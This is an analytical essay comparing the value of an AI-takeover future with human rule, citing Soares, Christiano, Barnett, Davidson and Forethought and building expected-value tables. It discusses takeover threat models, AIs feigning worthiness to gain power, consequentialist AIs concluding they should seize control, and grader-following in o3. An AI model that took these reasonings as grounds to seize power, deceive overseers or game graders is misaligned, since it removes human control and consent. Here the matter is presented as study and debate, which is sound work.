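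The time machine shows that optimization without consciousness is conceivable, but real AIs can't simply try every action. They have to model the world, remember, and direct their attention, and any of these might involve consciousness. Soares also believes that human consciousness depends on particular accidents of our evolution, and he gives odds of only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that lots of advanced alien species are conscious. He allows about a one-in-four chance that his models of the subject contain a huge mistake. He doesn't set out those models, so others can't easily check the estimate.

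He explains why intelligent behavior doesn't convince him that an AI has experiences. Suppose what mattered morally was silently telling yourself "I sneezed" after a sneeze. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons we do, but it would be rash to infer that they also make the silent remark, since sneezing doesn't require it. Concluding that an AI has experiences because it solves problems may be a similar mistake.

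He doesn't expect AIs to acquire kindness by accident either. He thinks humans care about strangers because our ancestors depended on people outside their families, were too stupid to calculate the exact advantage of every good deed, and evolved for too short a time afterward for their sympathies to narrow again. Yudkowsky reasons similarly, according to a commenter in a discussion of the later essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, that kindness depends on so many accidents that aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of it and AIs made by machine learning have almost none.

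This argument applies more strongly to a mind that has to develop kindness from scratch than to one that learns from people. A child can learn to read without reinventing writing. Similarly, if AIs can pick up concern for others from human text and keep it, the number of accidents that first produced it matters much less.

Soares's confidence surprised one reader, who used his categories to give a misaligned superintelligence a 10% chance of Conscious Meh, 60% of Unconscious Meh and 30% of Weak Dystopia. Before adjusting for other people's opinions, the reader would have split the probability about evenly between Unconscious Meh and Weak Dystopia. The reader's reason was that developers train AIs on goals that are meaningful to humans but aren't what humans really want, such as predicting what people will do, and an AI that pursued such a goal to extremes might create conscious beings and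 treat them badly.

On those numbers, a takeover would be worse than extinction unless the average Conscious Meh future were more than three times as good as the average Weak Dystopia was bad. Training on human data is a common reason for optimism about AI successors, but in this analysis it is a reason to fear a future worse than one filled with paperclips.

A defender of Soares replied that far more unconscious arrangements of matter than conscious ones have something to do with predicting humans, and that a functioning conscious mind is very complicated. This is the argument from priors again, with consciousness in place of goodness. It is weaker if the AI's goal favors simulating people in detail, because the AI would then not be producing arrangements at random.

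### Christiano's search for a good successor

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, was less certain than Soares. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), he wrote that a universe full of AIs could be good either because the AIs shared our preferences or because they flourished on their own terms and we were happy for them. He guessed that the second would recover about 25% of the expected value we lose by building unaligned AI, but said more thought could move his estimate to 0% or above 90%. If a human-run future were worth 0.4 and a takeover otherwise left nothing, a 25% recovery would make the AI-run future worth 0.1.

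Christiano didn't want people to reach such a number by sympathy alone. Many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his suggestion that this feeling comes from comparing AIs to the children we raise, and that it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations. Optimists picture AIs making strange new art across the galaxy, but he found it equally realistic to picture an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through space and doing its own strange version of maximizing profit.

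A soft drink company employs plenty of kind people and still sells as many soft drinks as it can, because it keeps the plans that make a profit. Similarly, an AI could understand human culture very well and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. The late snapshot of o3, which increasingly followed its grader, gives the comparison some support. But companies rely on employees who can refuse and customers who can leave, and an automated PepsiCo in control of a galaxy would have neither. No analogy can establish what AIs will want, so Christiano's is mainly useful for stopping people from assuming that the family comparison is the natural one.

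Paul Christiano called an AI a *good successor* if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0, a future run by that AI has to be worth more than 90% as much as a future with aligned AI. Being a moral patient isn't enough to meet this demanding standard. We could owe a conscious AI decent treatment and still have good reason not to give it the universe, just as the fact that it would be wrong to hurt someone isn't a reason to make them president.

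A good successor could still be quite unlike us. Suppose a civilization has a 30% chance of securing a good future, a 20% chance of dying out and a 50% chance of losing control to another civilization. If every successor faces the same odds, the chance *v* that things eventually go well satisfies *v* = 0.3 + 0.5 × *v*, so *v* is 0.6. If the successor is a paperclip maker that will never secure anything good, the chance is 0.3.

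On this view, losing control is much less bad if the successor is as likely as we were to reach a good outcome. A civilization may even have a reason to favor successors that would make the same choice in its place, because it would want its own predecessors to follow that policy. But it would have to judge the successor from very limited information, and an AI that wanted power would have a strong reason to appear to be a worthy successor.

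Christiano explicitly denied that greater intelligence implies greater moral value. He still preferred alignment by a wide margin, because it would let humans keep working out what they want the universe to contain. His 25% figure comes from uncertainty about which minds we should be glad to see flourish, and a deep atheist could share that uncertainty.

### Barnett's case that alignment may be neutral

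Matthew Barnett valued a misaligned AI future much more highly in 2024, at least for total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of welfare. Alignment usually aims to give AIs human preferences. Barnett points out that if AIs are moral patients, somebody's preferences will probably be satisfied whether or not developers succeed. A total utilitarian has no basic reason to care whether those preferences are human. So he thinks the long-run value of alignment, on this moral view, is very uncertain and plausibly about neutral.

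That would change if alignment led to more conscious beings or better lives. Barnett considers two arguments that it would, one about whether AIs will be conscious and the other about what they will want to create.

#### Would aligned AIs be more conscious?

Many people expect misaligned AIs to feel nothing because they think consciousness is rare and won't arise unless someone aims for it. Barnett replies that evolution seems to have produced it more than once. Humans and octopuses are probably both conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Leading theories also tend to explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than by anything special to living tissue, and machines could imitate that processing.

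The octopus comparison is weaker than it seems, because natural selection shaped both octopuses and humans to keep a vulnerable body alive, while language models are trained by a different process. Barnett's stronger point is that aligned and misaligned AIs would be trained in much the same way, so their different goals give little reason to expect one to be conscious and the other not.

The human future isn't necessarily better in expectation just because AIs might not be conscious. Suppose misaligned AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious and humans are certain to be. The two futures would have equal expected value if the AI-run future, given conscious AIs, contained about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as much value as the human one. It might do so by supporting more minds on the same energy, for example.

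#### Would they create more good lives?

Barnett takes more seriously the argument that aligned AIs would inherit a wish to create happy beings. Some humans are total utilitarians, so some aligned AIs would presumably serve them. But he still thinks it is a weak argument, because few people have this wish. Apart from having children, he says, humans mostly bring conscious creatures into existence to use them, as with animals raised for food.

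Ordinary morality often conflicts with total utilitarianism too. Most people want to keep wild places wild, even though the animals there suffer. No country that Barnett knows of has tried to raise its birth rate by forcing people to have children, or by letting parents sell their children's labor, though a strict total utilitarian might approve. A misaligned AI with less love of nature might cover a nature reserve with data centers that ran huge numbers of happy digital minds. Barnett says such an AI is easy to imagine, but this doesn't show that one is likely.

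Barnett thinks humans set a low standard by utilitarian lights, and that AIs which had learned human moral concepts could plausibly exceed it.

Barnett's case for decent motives in AIs relies on their training on human data, not on trust in intelligence. It would lose most of its support for a brilliant AI that had learned from something else, whereas someone who trusted intelligence would still expect that AI to be good. Barnett also suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently sophisticated minds, but this isn't trust in intelligence either, because a conscious mind can still be cruel.

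In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls it largely arbitrary to favor human values over AI values. His impartiality doesn't depend on how intelligent anyone is. He strongly dislikes many people's values but respects their autonomy anyway. He would bring misaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as people do with their children. This argument supports sharing power with AIs under a common set of laws, but it doesn't justify a takeover, which might leave humans with no legal rights.

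Barnett limits his claim of neutrality to total utilitarians who focus on the long-term future. He thinks alignment is clearly valuable for anyone who cares mainly about people alive now, and for anyone who wants the human species to survive for its own sake. He finds the first reason compelling and rejects the second as speciesist.

### Does good come from consumption or from design?

A commenter whom others in the discussion call Ryan wrote the long first reply to Barnett. He said he was explaining why Barnett had missed the main considerations, not giving his full case for preventing a takeover. He warned that he might be biased because he works in the field.

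Ryan expects nearly all the value of the far future to come from people who set out to create it. A computer designed to run the best possible lives could hold far more value than the same computer running a factory, even if the factory's workers are conscious. He therefore cares less about what the average person or AI consumes than about what the altruistic ones do.

Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he thinks trade could give altruists a larger share of resources than their share of the population. If most people spent their fortunes bidding against one another for land on Earth or the prettiest stars, altruists with 10% of the wealth could cheaply buy most of the computing power.

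He thinks selfishness would be about as common among AIs as among humans, so the comparison depends on how good the altruists' projects would be. He expects thoughtful humans to converge substantially toward views like his own after long reflection. He expects less agreement with AIs, because current training may give them complicated and slightly wrong values. Even an agent who shared his goal of creating good experiences might disagree with him about which are best, and the experiences it chose could easily be 100 times less valuable by his standards for the same computing power.

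Barnett answered that he saw no reason to discount selfish happiness. He argued that if an AI gives itself an extremely intense pleasure, a utilitarian should value it as much as the same pleasure given to somebody else out of kindness. Ryan replied that selfish agents who don't care about creating others will leave very few beings in the future. There are only about 10^10 humans, and there is a limit to how much pleasure they can experience.

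To see how much depends on this disagreement, suppose humans and AIs each spend 10% of their resources on deliberately creating good lives and consume the rest. A unit spent on good lives is worth 1 when humans spend it and, following Ryan's guess, 0.01 when AIs do. Consumption is worth the same in both cases.

| Value of each unit consumed | Human-run future | AI-run future | AI-run future as a share of the human one |
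|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.002 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

If consumption is nearly worthless, as Ryan believes, the AI future loses almost all of the value. If consumption is half as good as deliberate altruism, it loses less than a fifth. If AIs shared Ryan's idea of a good life, the two futures would be worth the same in both cases. His pessimism therefore requires both that design matters much more than consumption and that AIs would design the wrong things.

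The first claim seems right for anyone who adds up welfare, since a selfish owner of a galaxy has no reason to fill it with happy minds and a utilitarian does. The second is less certain because it assumes that humans would converge. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that reflection would leave even like-minded people disagreeing widely, other humans' favorite experiences might also be worth a hundredth as much to Ryan.

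Barnett suggested that the point about population could instead favor misaligned AIs. If alignment makes ten billion humans extremely rich, a total utilitarian might prefer a much larger number of AIs who each consume less. Ryan answered that the value in either case would be negligible compared with what deliberate altruists would create. He also doubted that AIs would care about their own experiences, since current training seems more likely to make them care about outcomes in the world.

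At that point Ryan said they weren't making progress. Barnett asked him to state his assumptions and conclusion concisely, and to explain why humans would be more likely than AIs to reflect and to aim at the good, and why spending on altruism should matter more than consumption. The exchange ended there. Ryan had already partly answered both questions, but he hadn't argued for the convergence among humans that his position needed.

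#### A thousand values out of a million

Another commenter, Rohin, agreed with Ryan and offered a simple model. In it, there are a million sets of values that all use human moral concepts, and one of them is yours. Humans hold a thousand of these sets, including yours, and give each equal weight, so an AI aligned with humans gives your values a weight of 1/1,000.

A misaligned AI holds some number *S* of the million at random. Your values are among them with probability *S*/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/*S*, so their expected weight is 1/1,000,000 whatever *S* is. The aligned AI is therefore a thousand times better for you. The model assumes that Barnett is right that AIs learn human moral concepts, but shows that this isn't enough, because you already know that some humans share your values, and a new random draw would probably leave those values out.

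Barnett objected that each new generation of humans also forms its values anew. He argued that hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, so utilitarians should also worry about their grandchildren's values. Rohin shared some of this worry, saying he would be unhappy about descendants who believed in glory through war and slavery. But he expected his values to match those of future humans more closely than those of misaligned AIs, because he shares much more background with future humans.

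Barnett then asked about other large changes, such as genetic engineering, uploading people to computers, and conscious aliens with human-level intelligence arriving on Earth through a portal. Rohin was comfortable with the first two. The aliens worried him less than misaligned AI in general because they wouldn't be superintelligent.

Barnett's better answer is that utilitarianism may not be one arbitrary item in a list of a million. He compares it to building pyramids. Humans aren't obsessed with pyramids, and a pyramid is a simple shape, so we might expect aliens to build about as many as we do, or more. Creating lots of good experiences is also a fairly simple goal, which conscious minds of many kinds might discover. If 1% of human values and 1% of an AI's values are utilitarian, Rohin's thousandfold advantage disappears.

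The comparison works only for goals that really are simple. "Create good experiences" is a short phrase, but someone has to decide which experiences are good, and Ryan's factor of 100 comes from that decision. Total utilitarians can accept Barnett's answer only if they would be pleased with almost any kind of happiness.

### Options and by-products

Another reader of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argued that even a total utilitarian who thought alignment neutral should support it to keep options open, since humans could still let AIs with inhuman values spread through space if that turned out to be good. Barnett answered that delay isn't neutral, because the present generation will be replaced anyway, either by AIs or by more humans. Ryan added that the option is worth something to you only if you expect those in charge to use it well. A utilitarian who expects humans to spend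 almost everything on consumption, and sees little value in that, has less reason to keep the option open.

Ryan had also read Barnett as saying that most value would come from the minds of AIs working to supply consumers. Barnett first accepted this as roughly accurate, then withdrew his endorsement. He finds the idea plausible in some scenarios, but his argument depends on the claim that AI consumption is no worse than human consumption.

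A more sympathetic reader thought Barnett should have paid more attention to work. AIs might spend much more of their time producing than consuming, so how work feels to them could determine whether their civilization is good or bad. This reader guessed that intelligent machines wouldn't need pain, because they could foresee danger, but that fear and stress might still be useful to them. If so, a future of busy, conscious AIs could be worse than an empty universe, even if none of them wished anyone harm.

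The same reader suggested why so many people assume that a misaligned AI would have no inner life. In Yudkowsky's view, intelligence is a process of optimizing for goals, and joy, curiosity and friendship are some of the goals humans happen to have. Someone who pictures AI as only the optimizing process won't be persuaded by the example of octopuses, and wouldn't call what the AI builds a civilization. Soares and Barnett's disagreement is largely about whether this picture fits the systems companies are building.

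None of the analysts in the table below values an AI-run future because its rulers would be intelligent. Even Davidson, who leaned toward an AI ruler over a human dictator, based this on how developers train AIs.

| Author | Value of a misaligned AI's future | Where that value would come from | Attitude behind the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | About 0 | Almost nowhere, since he expects no conscious beings and nothing else of interest | Deep atheism about AI, with high hopes for humans |
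| Christiano | About 25% of the value a takeover would otherwise destroy, with a range from 0% to over 90% | AIs flourishing on their own terms | Distrust of bare intelligence, but openness to some unfamiliar minds |
| Barnett | For a total utilitarian, plausibly about the same as a human-run future | The AIs' own satisfaction, and moral concepts learned from humans | Neither, since he relies on impartiality and human training data |
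| Ryan | Well below a human-run future, with no overall figure | Whatever good lives the AIs deliberately create | Close to deep atheism, with some trust that thoughtful humans converge |

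## How each attitude changes the calculation

A small model can show how much of the disagreement about AI takeover comes from trust in intelligence and how much from other assumptions. Its numbers are illustrative. As before, an empty universe scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1.

Suppose that whoever runs the future either comes to know and pursue the good or doesn't. Let cA be the chance that AI rulers do, and cH the chance that human rulers do. A future whose rulers pursue the good is worth *g*, whoever they are. If the rulers don't pursue it, the future is worth *a* under AIs and *h* under humans. Then:

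V(AI) = cA × *g* + (1 − cA) × *a*

V(human) = cH × *g* + (1 − cH) × *h*

The loss from a takeover is V(human) − V(AI).

The calculation uses 0.9 for *g*, the point at which MacAskill and Moorhouse start calling a future "near-best". Rulers who don't care about the good may still produce some of it, because people want pleasant lives for themselves and nearly any large project requires knowledge and engineering, which may be valuable in themselves. But Forethought's essay on convergence points out that people produce less of something when they want it only as a means. Someone who buys books to be well read will own fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible. The calculation therefore uses 0.08 for *h* (self-interested humans) and 0.01 for *a* (indifferent AIs), on the guess that the AIs would leave less of value.

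### Equal and unequal chances

Someone who expects minds to improve as they become more intelligent should also expect this of people who enhance themselves, and perhaps of people with superintelligent advisers. A thorough deep atheist doubts humans as well as AIs. We can therefore start by giving humans and AIs the same chance, *c*. The terms containing *g* then cancel, and the loss is (1 − *c*) × (*h* − *a*).

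For a deep atheist who puts *c* at 0.02, the AI-run future is worth 0.0278 and the human-run one 0.0964, a loss of 0.0686. For someone who trusts intelligence and puts *c* at 0.8, the values are 0.722 and 0.736, a loss of 0.014. Trust shrinks the loss by about four fifths, but a takeover is still the worse outcome at any *c* below 1, as long as *h* is larger than *a*.

A person has to think that AIs would find and follow the good more often than humans would to prefer the takeover. They might think so because people avoid moral truths that would require them to give something up. If the probability of finding and following the good is 0.6 for AIs (cA) and 0.3 for humans (cH), the AI-run future is worth 0.544 and the human-run one 0.326. The two are equal when cA is (0.326 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.355, so AIs need a lead of less than six percentage points. A small lead is enough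 because good rulers are worth so much more in this model than indifferent ones, whether human or AI.

| Attitude | cA | cH | AI-run future | Human-run future | Loss from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts both | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.096 | 0.069 |
| Distrusts only AIs | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.028 | 0.326 | 0.298 |
| Trusts both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.736 | 0.014 |
| Trusts AIs more | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.544 | 0.326 | −0.218 |

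The largest loss belongs to the person who distrusts only AIs. Someone who distrusts humans as well has less to lose.

People who trust AIs more also have to explain why humans would do so badly with good AIs around. If most advanced AIs would become good, humans who stayed in charge could build some and take their advice. Keeping cH at 0.3 means assuming that people would mostly ignore that advice, as Adelstein expects.

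### What a takeover reveals about the AIs

So far, cA has described advanced AIs in general. But good AIs may be much less likely to take over, so the AIs that rule after a takeover may be less likely to be good.

Suppose advanced AI has a 60% chance of becoming good. Good AI has a 5% chance of taking over, and AI that isn't good has a 50% chance. Out of 1,000 cases, good AI takes over in 30 of 600, and AI that isn't good takes over in 200 of 400. Good AI therefore accounts for 30 of the 230 takeovers, or about 13%. With cA at 0.13, the AI-run future is worth about 0.126. A human-run future is still worth 0.326, so the takeover is again worse, by 0.2.

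This result depends heavily on how often good AIs would seize power. The next table varies that chance and leaves everything else alone.

| Chance that good AI takes over | Chance that AI is good, given a takeover | AI-run future | Loss from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.126 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 23% | 0.215 | 0.111 |
| 25% | 43% | 0.391 | −0.065 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.544 | −0.218 |

The sign changes at about 18%. A good AI might well exceed that figure if it were a consequentialist, judging actions only by their results. It would value the future at 0.9 under its own rule and 0.326 under ours, and conclude that it should take over. The lower a person's opinion of human rule, the stronger they should expect this motive to be. A good AI that also cared about consent would have a reason not to take over.

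Davidson relies on the same point when he argues that a takeover reveals more about an AI's respect for rules than about its aims. "All consequentialists want to take over!" he writes in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He adds that teaching an AI to accept correction might be hard for reasons that don't apply to teaching it good aims.

A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, replied that takeovers and bad aims share a cause, because difficult alignment makes both more likely. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, 90% of AIs have good aims and 10% take over. If it is hard, 30% have good aims and 50% take over. In each case, an AI's aims have no effect on whether it takes over. A takeover still raises the chance that alignment is hard to 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5),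 or 83%, and so lowers the chance of good aims from 60% to 40%. The AI-run future is then worth 0.366, slightly more than the human one. So even on Davidson's assumption, a takeover is evidence of bad aims because of the shared cause, but the update is smaller.

The timing of the AI's improvement also matters. A person might think that minds become good only after long reflection at well above the human level. An AI that seized power earlier would have done so before it improved, so the takeover would be little evidence about what it later became. This reasoning holds only if the AI doesn't protect its original goals in the meantime. If humans willingly hand over control after testing the AIs, there is no takeover to treat as evidence.

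### What it reveals about the humans

A takeover is also evidence about the people who let it happen. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) discusses this for existential catastrophes in general. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an expected future worth 19% of the best future, or badly run, with one worth 1%. The risk of catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world they saved has a 38 / (38 + 2), or 95%, chance of being badly run. Its expected future is worth only 1.9% of the best, compared with an average of 10% across the two worlds.

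Someone deciding whether to work against takeover should therefore compare the AI-run future with the future of a world that nearly lost control. In the example with cH at 0.3, suppose the world is equally likely to be well or badly run, and the human-run future is worth 0.5 if it is well run and 0.152 if it isn't, which keeps the average at 0.326. Suppose also that the chance of takeover is 10% in a well-run world and 36% in a badly run one, which keeps the average at 23%. A world that nearly lost control is then more likely to be badly run, so its human-run future is worth about 0.228 on average. If the AI-run future is still worth 0.126, the loss from takeover is about 0.1, half the earlier figure.

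Another effect may work in the opposite direction. Nobody knows how much ability the best possible algorithms could get out of a given amount of computing. If they could get a great deal, AI will probably become dangerous faster, but each computer could also support more value. Worlds that needed rescuing from AI would then have better futures than average. Forethought thinks this is the weaker consideration but calls the matter debatable.

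### What one percentage point is worth

Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.01 times the loss from a takeover. The figures below are in ten-thousandths of the value of the best achievable future. The last column uses the 5% chance of takeover for good AIs and the 50% chance for other AIs, and leaves out the adjustment for badly run worlds.

| Attitude | If a takeover is no evidence about the AIs | If it is evidence |
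|---|---|---|
| Distrusts both | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Distrusts only AIs | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| Trusts both | 1.4 | 47.2 |
| Trusts AIs more | −21.8 | 20.0 |

The update almost reverses the ranking. The person who trusts both humans and AIs had little reason to prevent a takeover at first, but now has more reason per percentage point of risk than anyone else in the table. They expect humans to do very well, and the AIs that take over are the exceptions to their optimism about AIs. They also think a takeover is less likely, since they expect most AIs to be good. The model gives a 14% chance of takeover under their assumptions, compared with 49% for someone who distrusts both. Even so, eliminating the risk would be worth about 0.066 to the person who trusts both and about 0.042 to the person who distrusts both.

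Improving human rule looks even better on this measure. If humans keep control, each extra percentage point on cH adds 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.08), or 82 ten-thousandths. Multiplying by the chance that humans keep control gives 42 ten-thousandths for the two attitudes with a 49% chance of takeover, and about 70 for the person who trusts both. In every row, this is more than the value of a one-point change in takeover risk.

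Forethought reaches a similar result with its SF model, in which the value of the future is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. If the chance of survival is 80% and the future would be worth 10% of the best possible one, raising the future's value by one percentage point does eight times as much good as raising the chance of survival by one point. But neither calculation includes how hard it is to gain a point. Nobody knows how to make a civilization wiser by a given amount, and Forethought thinks that if the case for such work fails, the most likely reason is that the work is too difficult.

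The SF model also counts AI takeover as a failure to survive, with a value within 0.001 of zero. Even the deep atheist's AI-run future, at 0.028, is above that range. Treating the AI-run future as exactly 0 makes little practical difference for someone whose human benchmark is high, but it would overstate the loss by about 40% for a person who distrusts both humans and AIs.

### Suffering, happy AIs and displaced aliens

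Setting *a* to 0.01 assumes that indifferent AIs would leave a universe with almost nothing of moral significance in it. If they created great suffering, *a* would be negative, and if they led happy lives themselves, it could be much higher. In the table below, the last column keeps cH at 0.3 and uses the 13% chance that AI rulers are good after a takeover. The other columns use equal chances without that update.

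| Value of *a* | Loss if *c* is 0.02 for both | Loss if *c* is 0.8 for both | Loss after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.176 | 0.036 | 0.296 |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.014 | 0.200 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.139 |
| 0.3 | −0.216 | −0.044 | −0.052 |

For a deep atheist who distrusts humans as much as AIs, the comparison depends only on whether *a* is below *h*. Barnett suggests in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that alignment may be neutral for total utilitarians, which amounts to treating *a* and *h* as about equal. A person who doesn't trust intelligence at all can therefore be indifferent to AI rule, or favor it just because they believe the AIs would enjoy themselves more than humans would.

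The weight a person gives to suffering can determine whether *a* is positive or negative. MacAskill guesses that, after allowing for uncertainty about ethics, bad things like suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things like happiness. Suppose an AI civilization would be worth 0.1 if every mind in it were happy, but one mind in ten suffers as intensely as the others are happy. With equal weights, *a* is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.08. If suffering counts four times as much, *a* is 0.05. If it counts ten times as much, *a* is −0.01, which makes the civilization worse than an empty universe.

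Human rule could also be worth less than zero if rival groups carried out threats against one another. Forethought's essay on convergence at one point supposes that the right view of ethics limits how much good things can add and how much bad things can subtract, with equal limits, and counts the two separately. A vast civilization with a little of everything might then reach both limits and be worth nothing. A person who sets *h* at or below *a* for this reason has no long-run case against a takeover if humans and AIs have equal chances.

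Aliens complicate the comparison between an AI takeover and extinction more than the comparison between a takeover and human rule. If aliens would otherwise have put distant galaxies to good use, AIs that fill those galaxies with paperclips prevent that, so their civilization could be worse than none even if nobody in it suffers. But a human civilization that spread equally far would displace the same aliens, so the loss from a takeover, relative to human rule, stays the same.

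### When control comes in degrees

An existing spreadsheet model of attempts to steer AI is built around four questions. How morally aligned would a superintelligence's goals be? How morally aligned would future human goals be? How much would superintelligence increase or decrease human agency, meaning the share of decisions that follow somebody's expressed preferences? How would a given intervention change the answers? Its author compares a world where superintelligence arises suddenly with one where safety research booms and another where governments achieve some AI policy goal.

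The questions about goals correspond roughly to V(AI) and V(human). The question about agency allows for shared control, whereas the simpler model gives all control to one side. If humans kept a tenth of the decisions after a takeover, and value rose linearly with their share of control, a future worth 0.126 would rise to 0.146. If they kept half, it would be worth 0.226. Trade between humans and AIs could make a small share of control worth more than this if each side cared about different parts of space.

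Safety research can change several things at once. If it raised the chance of advanced AI becoming good from 60% to 70% in the example, the chance of takeover would fall from 23% to 18.5%, and the value of the AI-run future after a takeover would rise from 0.126 to 0.178. Together these changes are worth about 0.019, twice as much as reducing the chance of takeover by the same 4.5 points by physically restraining AIs without changing their values.

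Waiting for safer AI also has a downside, because a civilization loses time it could have spent doing better. The spreadsheet's author thinks this loss is tiny over the long run, since people confined to Earth could last something like 500 million years, and a century is 0.00002% of that. Even for someone who trusts both humans and AIs and learns nothing from a takeover, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about a thousand times more than the lost century. Those who trust AIs more than humans wouldn't want any delay unless they accepted the update. The calculation also leaves out anyone who would die waiting for medicines that AI might have invented.

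### Giving more weight to higher stakes

Most people aren't sure which row of these tables they belong in. In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse weigh three scenarios: almost no minds converge, only humans converge with one another, or humans, AIs and aliens broadly converge.

They recommend acting much more on the assumption of broad convergence, even for someone who isn't confident in it. Their main reason, which they also give against seeking power for oneself, is that effort achieves more where the future has more value to protect.

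That reasoning works well for extinction. If everyone dies, the loss is the whole human benchmark, which is 0.736 when *c* is 0.8 and only 0.096 when *c* is 0.02. A takeover is different because the AIs might converge too. We can give the scenario in which only humans converge a credence of 10%, since MacAskill and Moorhouse find it implausible, and split the rest equally, with *c* at 0.8 for minds that tend to converge and 0.02 for minds that don't.

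| Scenario | Credence | Loss without the update | Loss with the update | Share of expected loss with the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no convergence | 45% | 0.069 | 0.085 | 22% |
| Only humans converge | 10% | 0.708 | 0.724 | 42% |
| Broad convergence | 45% | 0.014 | 0.472 | 35% |

The shares assume that takeovers are rarer when most AIs are good. Without the update, and with takeover equally likely in every scenario, broad convergence would account for only 6% of the expected loss, and the scenario in which only humans converge would account for about two thirds. An unlikely scenario can therefore dominate the decision, but it may not be the one MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend focusing on. The scenario with the highest stakes depends on what a person is trying to prevent.

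Their other reason, which they call much more debatable, is about how much a person cares. MacAskill expects that if minds broadly converge, he would on reflection have strong preferences about what happens across the cosmos. If they don't, he expects his preferences to stay closer to common sense and that he would care less about distant galaxies. A value of 0.5 could therefore matter more to him under broad convergence. If he cared ten times as much about outcomes in that scenario, its share of the expected loss in the table would rise from 35% to about 85%.

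This idea resembles what Carlsmith calls "the realist's wager". Some philosophers doubt that there are moral facts independent of our minds and irreducible to natural facts. But they think almost everything that matters would happen in worlds where such facts exist, so they conclude that we should act as if they do. Carlsmith rejects the wager. Most people would still want to save a drowning child after learning that no such facts existed, so it is hard to see why the stakes in that world should be close to zero. MacAskill's version is more modest because it describes what he expects to want and leaves others free to want something else.

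### Deaths, rights and consent

None of these calculations includes the deaths of people alive when a takeover happens. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that about half of them would die in expectation, with a 25% chance that everyone does. Some would die because killing people makes it easier to seize or keep power. Others would die as a side effect of AIs expanding their industry, perhaps because it boiled the oceans, and a few because the AIs actively wanted to kill them.

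The estimate is no higher because keeping people alive would take so few resources. Protecting them might delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and Redwood Research estimates that this would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI might accept that loss if it cared about humans even slightly, or if it hoped to trade with aliens who did. One reader who followed the same reasoning couldn't put the chance of AIs caring even slightly any higher than 10% to 15%. That disagreement is close to the one between the two attitudes, but here slight concern for humans could save billions of people while leaving the long-run value of the future almost unchanged.

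If half of the world's eight billion people would die in a takeover, cutting its probability by one percentage point saves 40 million lives in expectation. Governments already price much smaller risks, using a method the economist Charles Jones explained to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The US government generally values a life at $10 million when it sets safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of one person's death is worth $100,000, more than the country's yearly output per person. On Redwood's estimate, each percentage point of takeover risk adds half a percentage point to each person's risk of death, so avoiding it is worth $50,000 per American. This figure doesn't depend on what the AIs would do with the galaxies afterwards, so someone who trusts AIs more than humans and would welcome their rule in the long run still has this reason to prevent a takeover.

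For a strict longtermist, who thinks nearly all value lies in the distant future, adding these deaths to the model hardly changes the total, because four billion lives are few compared with the populations that galaxies could support. Most people don't reason this way about those they live with. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people in the present should count in the decision, although his essays focus on long-term outcomes.

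He also sets aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process, which a takeover by definition is not. One way to include consent would be to subtract a fixed penalty from the value of the AI-run future. In the case where AIs were ahead by 0.218, any larger penalty would reverse the verdict. But many people would say that consent doesn't work like a penalty, since a thief has no right to your money however much better he would spend it.

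The same objection can apply to human rule. If AIs turn out to be moral patients, a civilization that made them work and gave them no rights would also be governing without consent. Forethought expects that people might deny AIs rights out of self-interest, even if granting them were the right thing to do. Anyone who rates the AI-run future lower because it ignores what humans want should also rate that human-run future lower for ignoring what AIs want.
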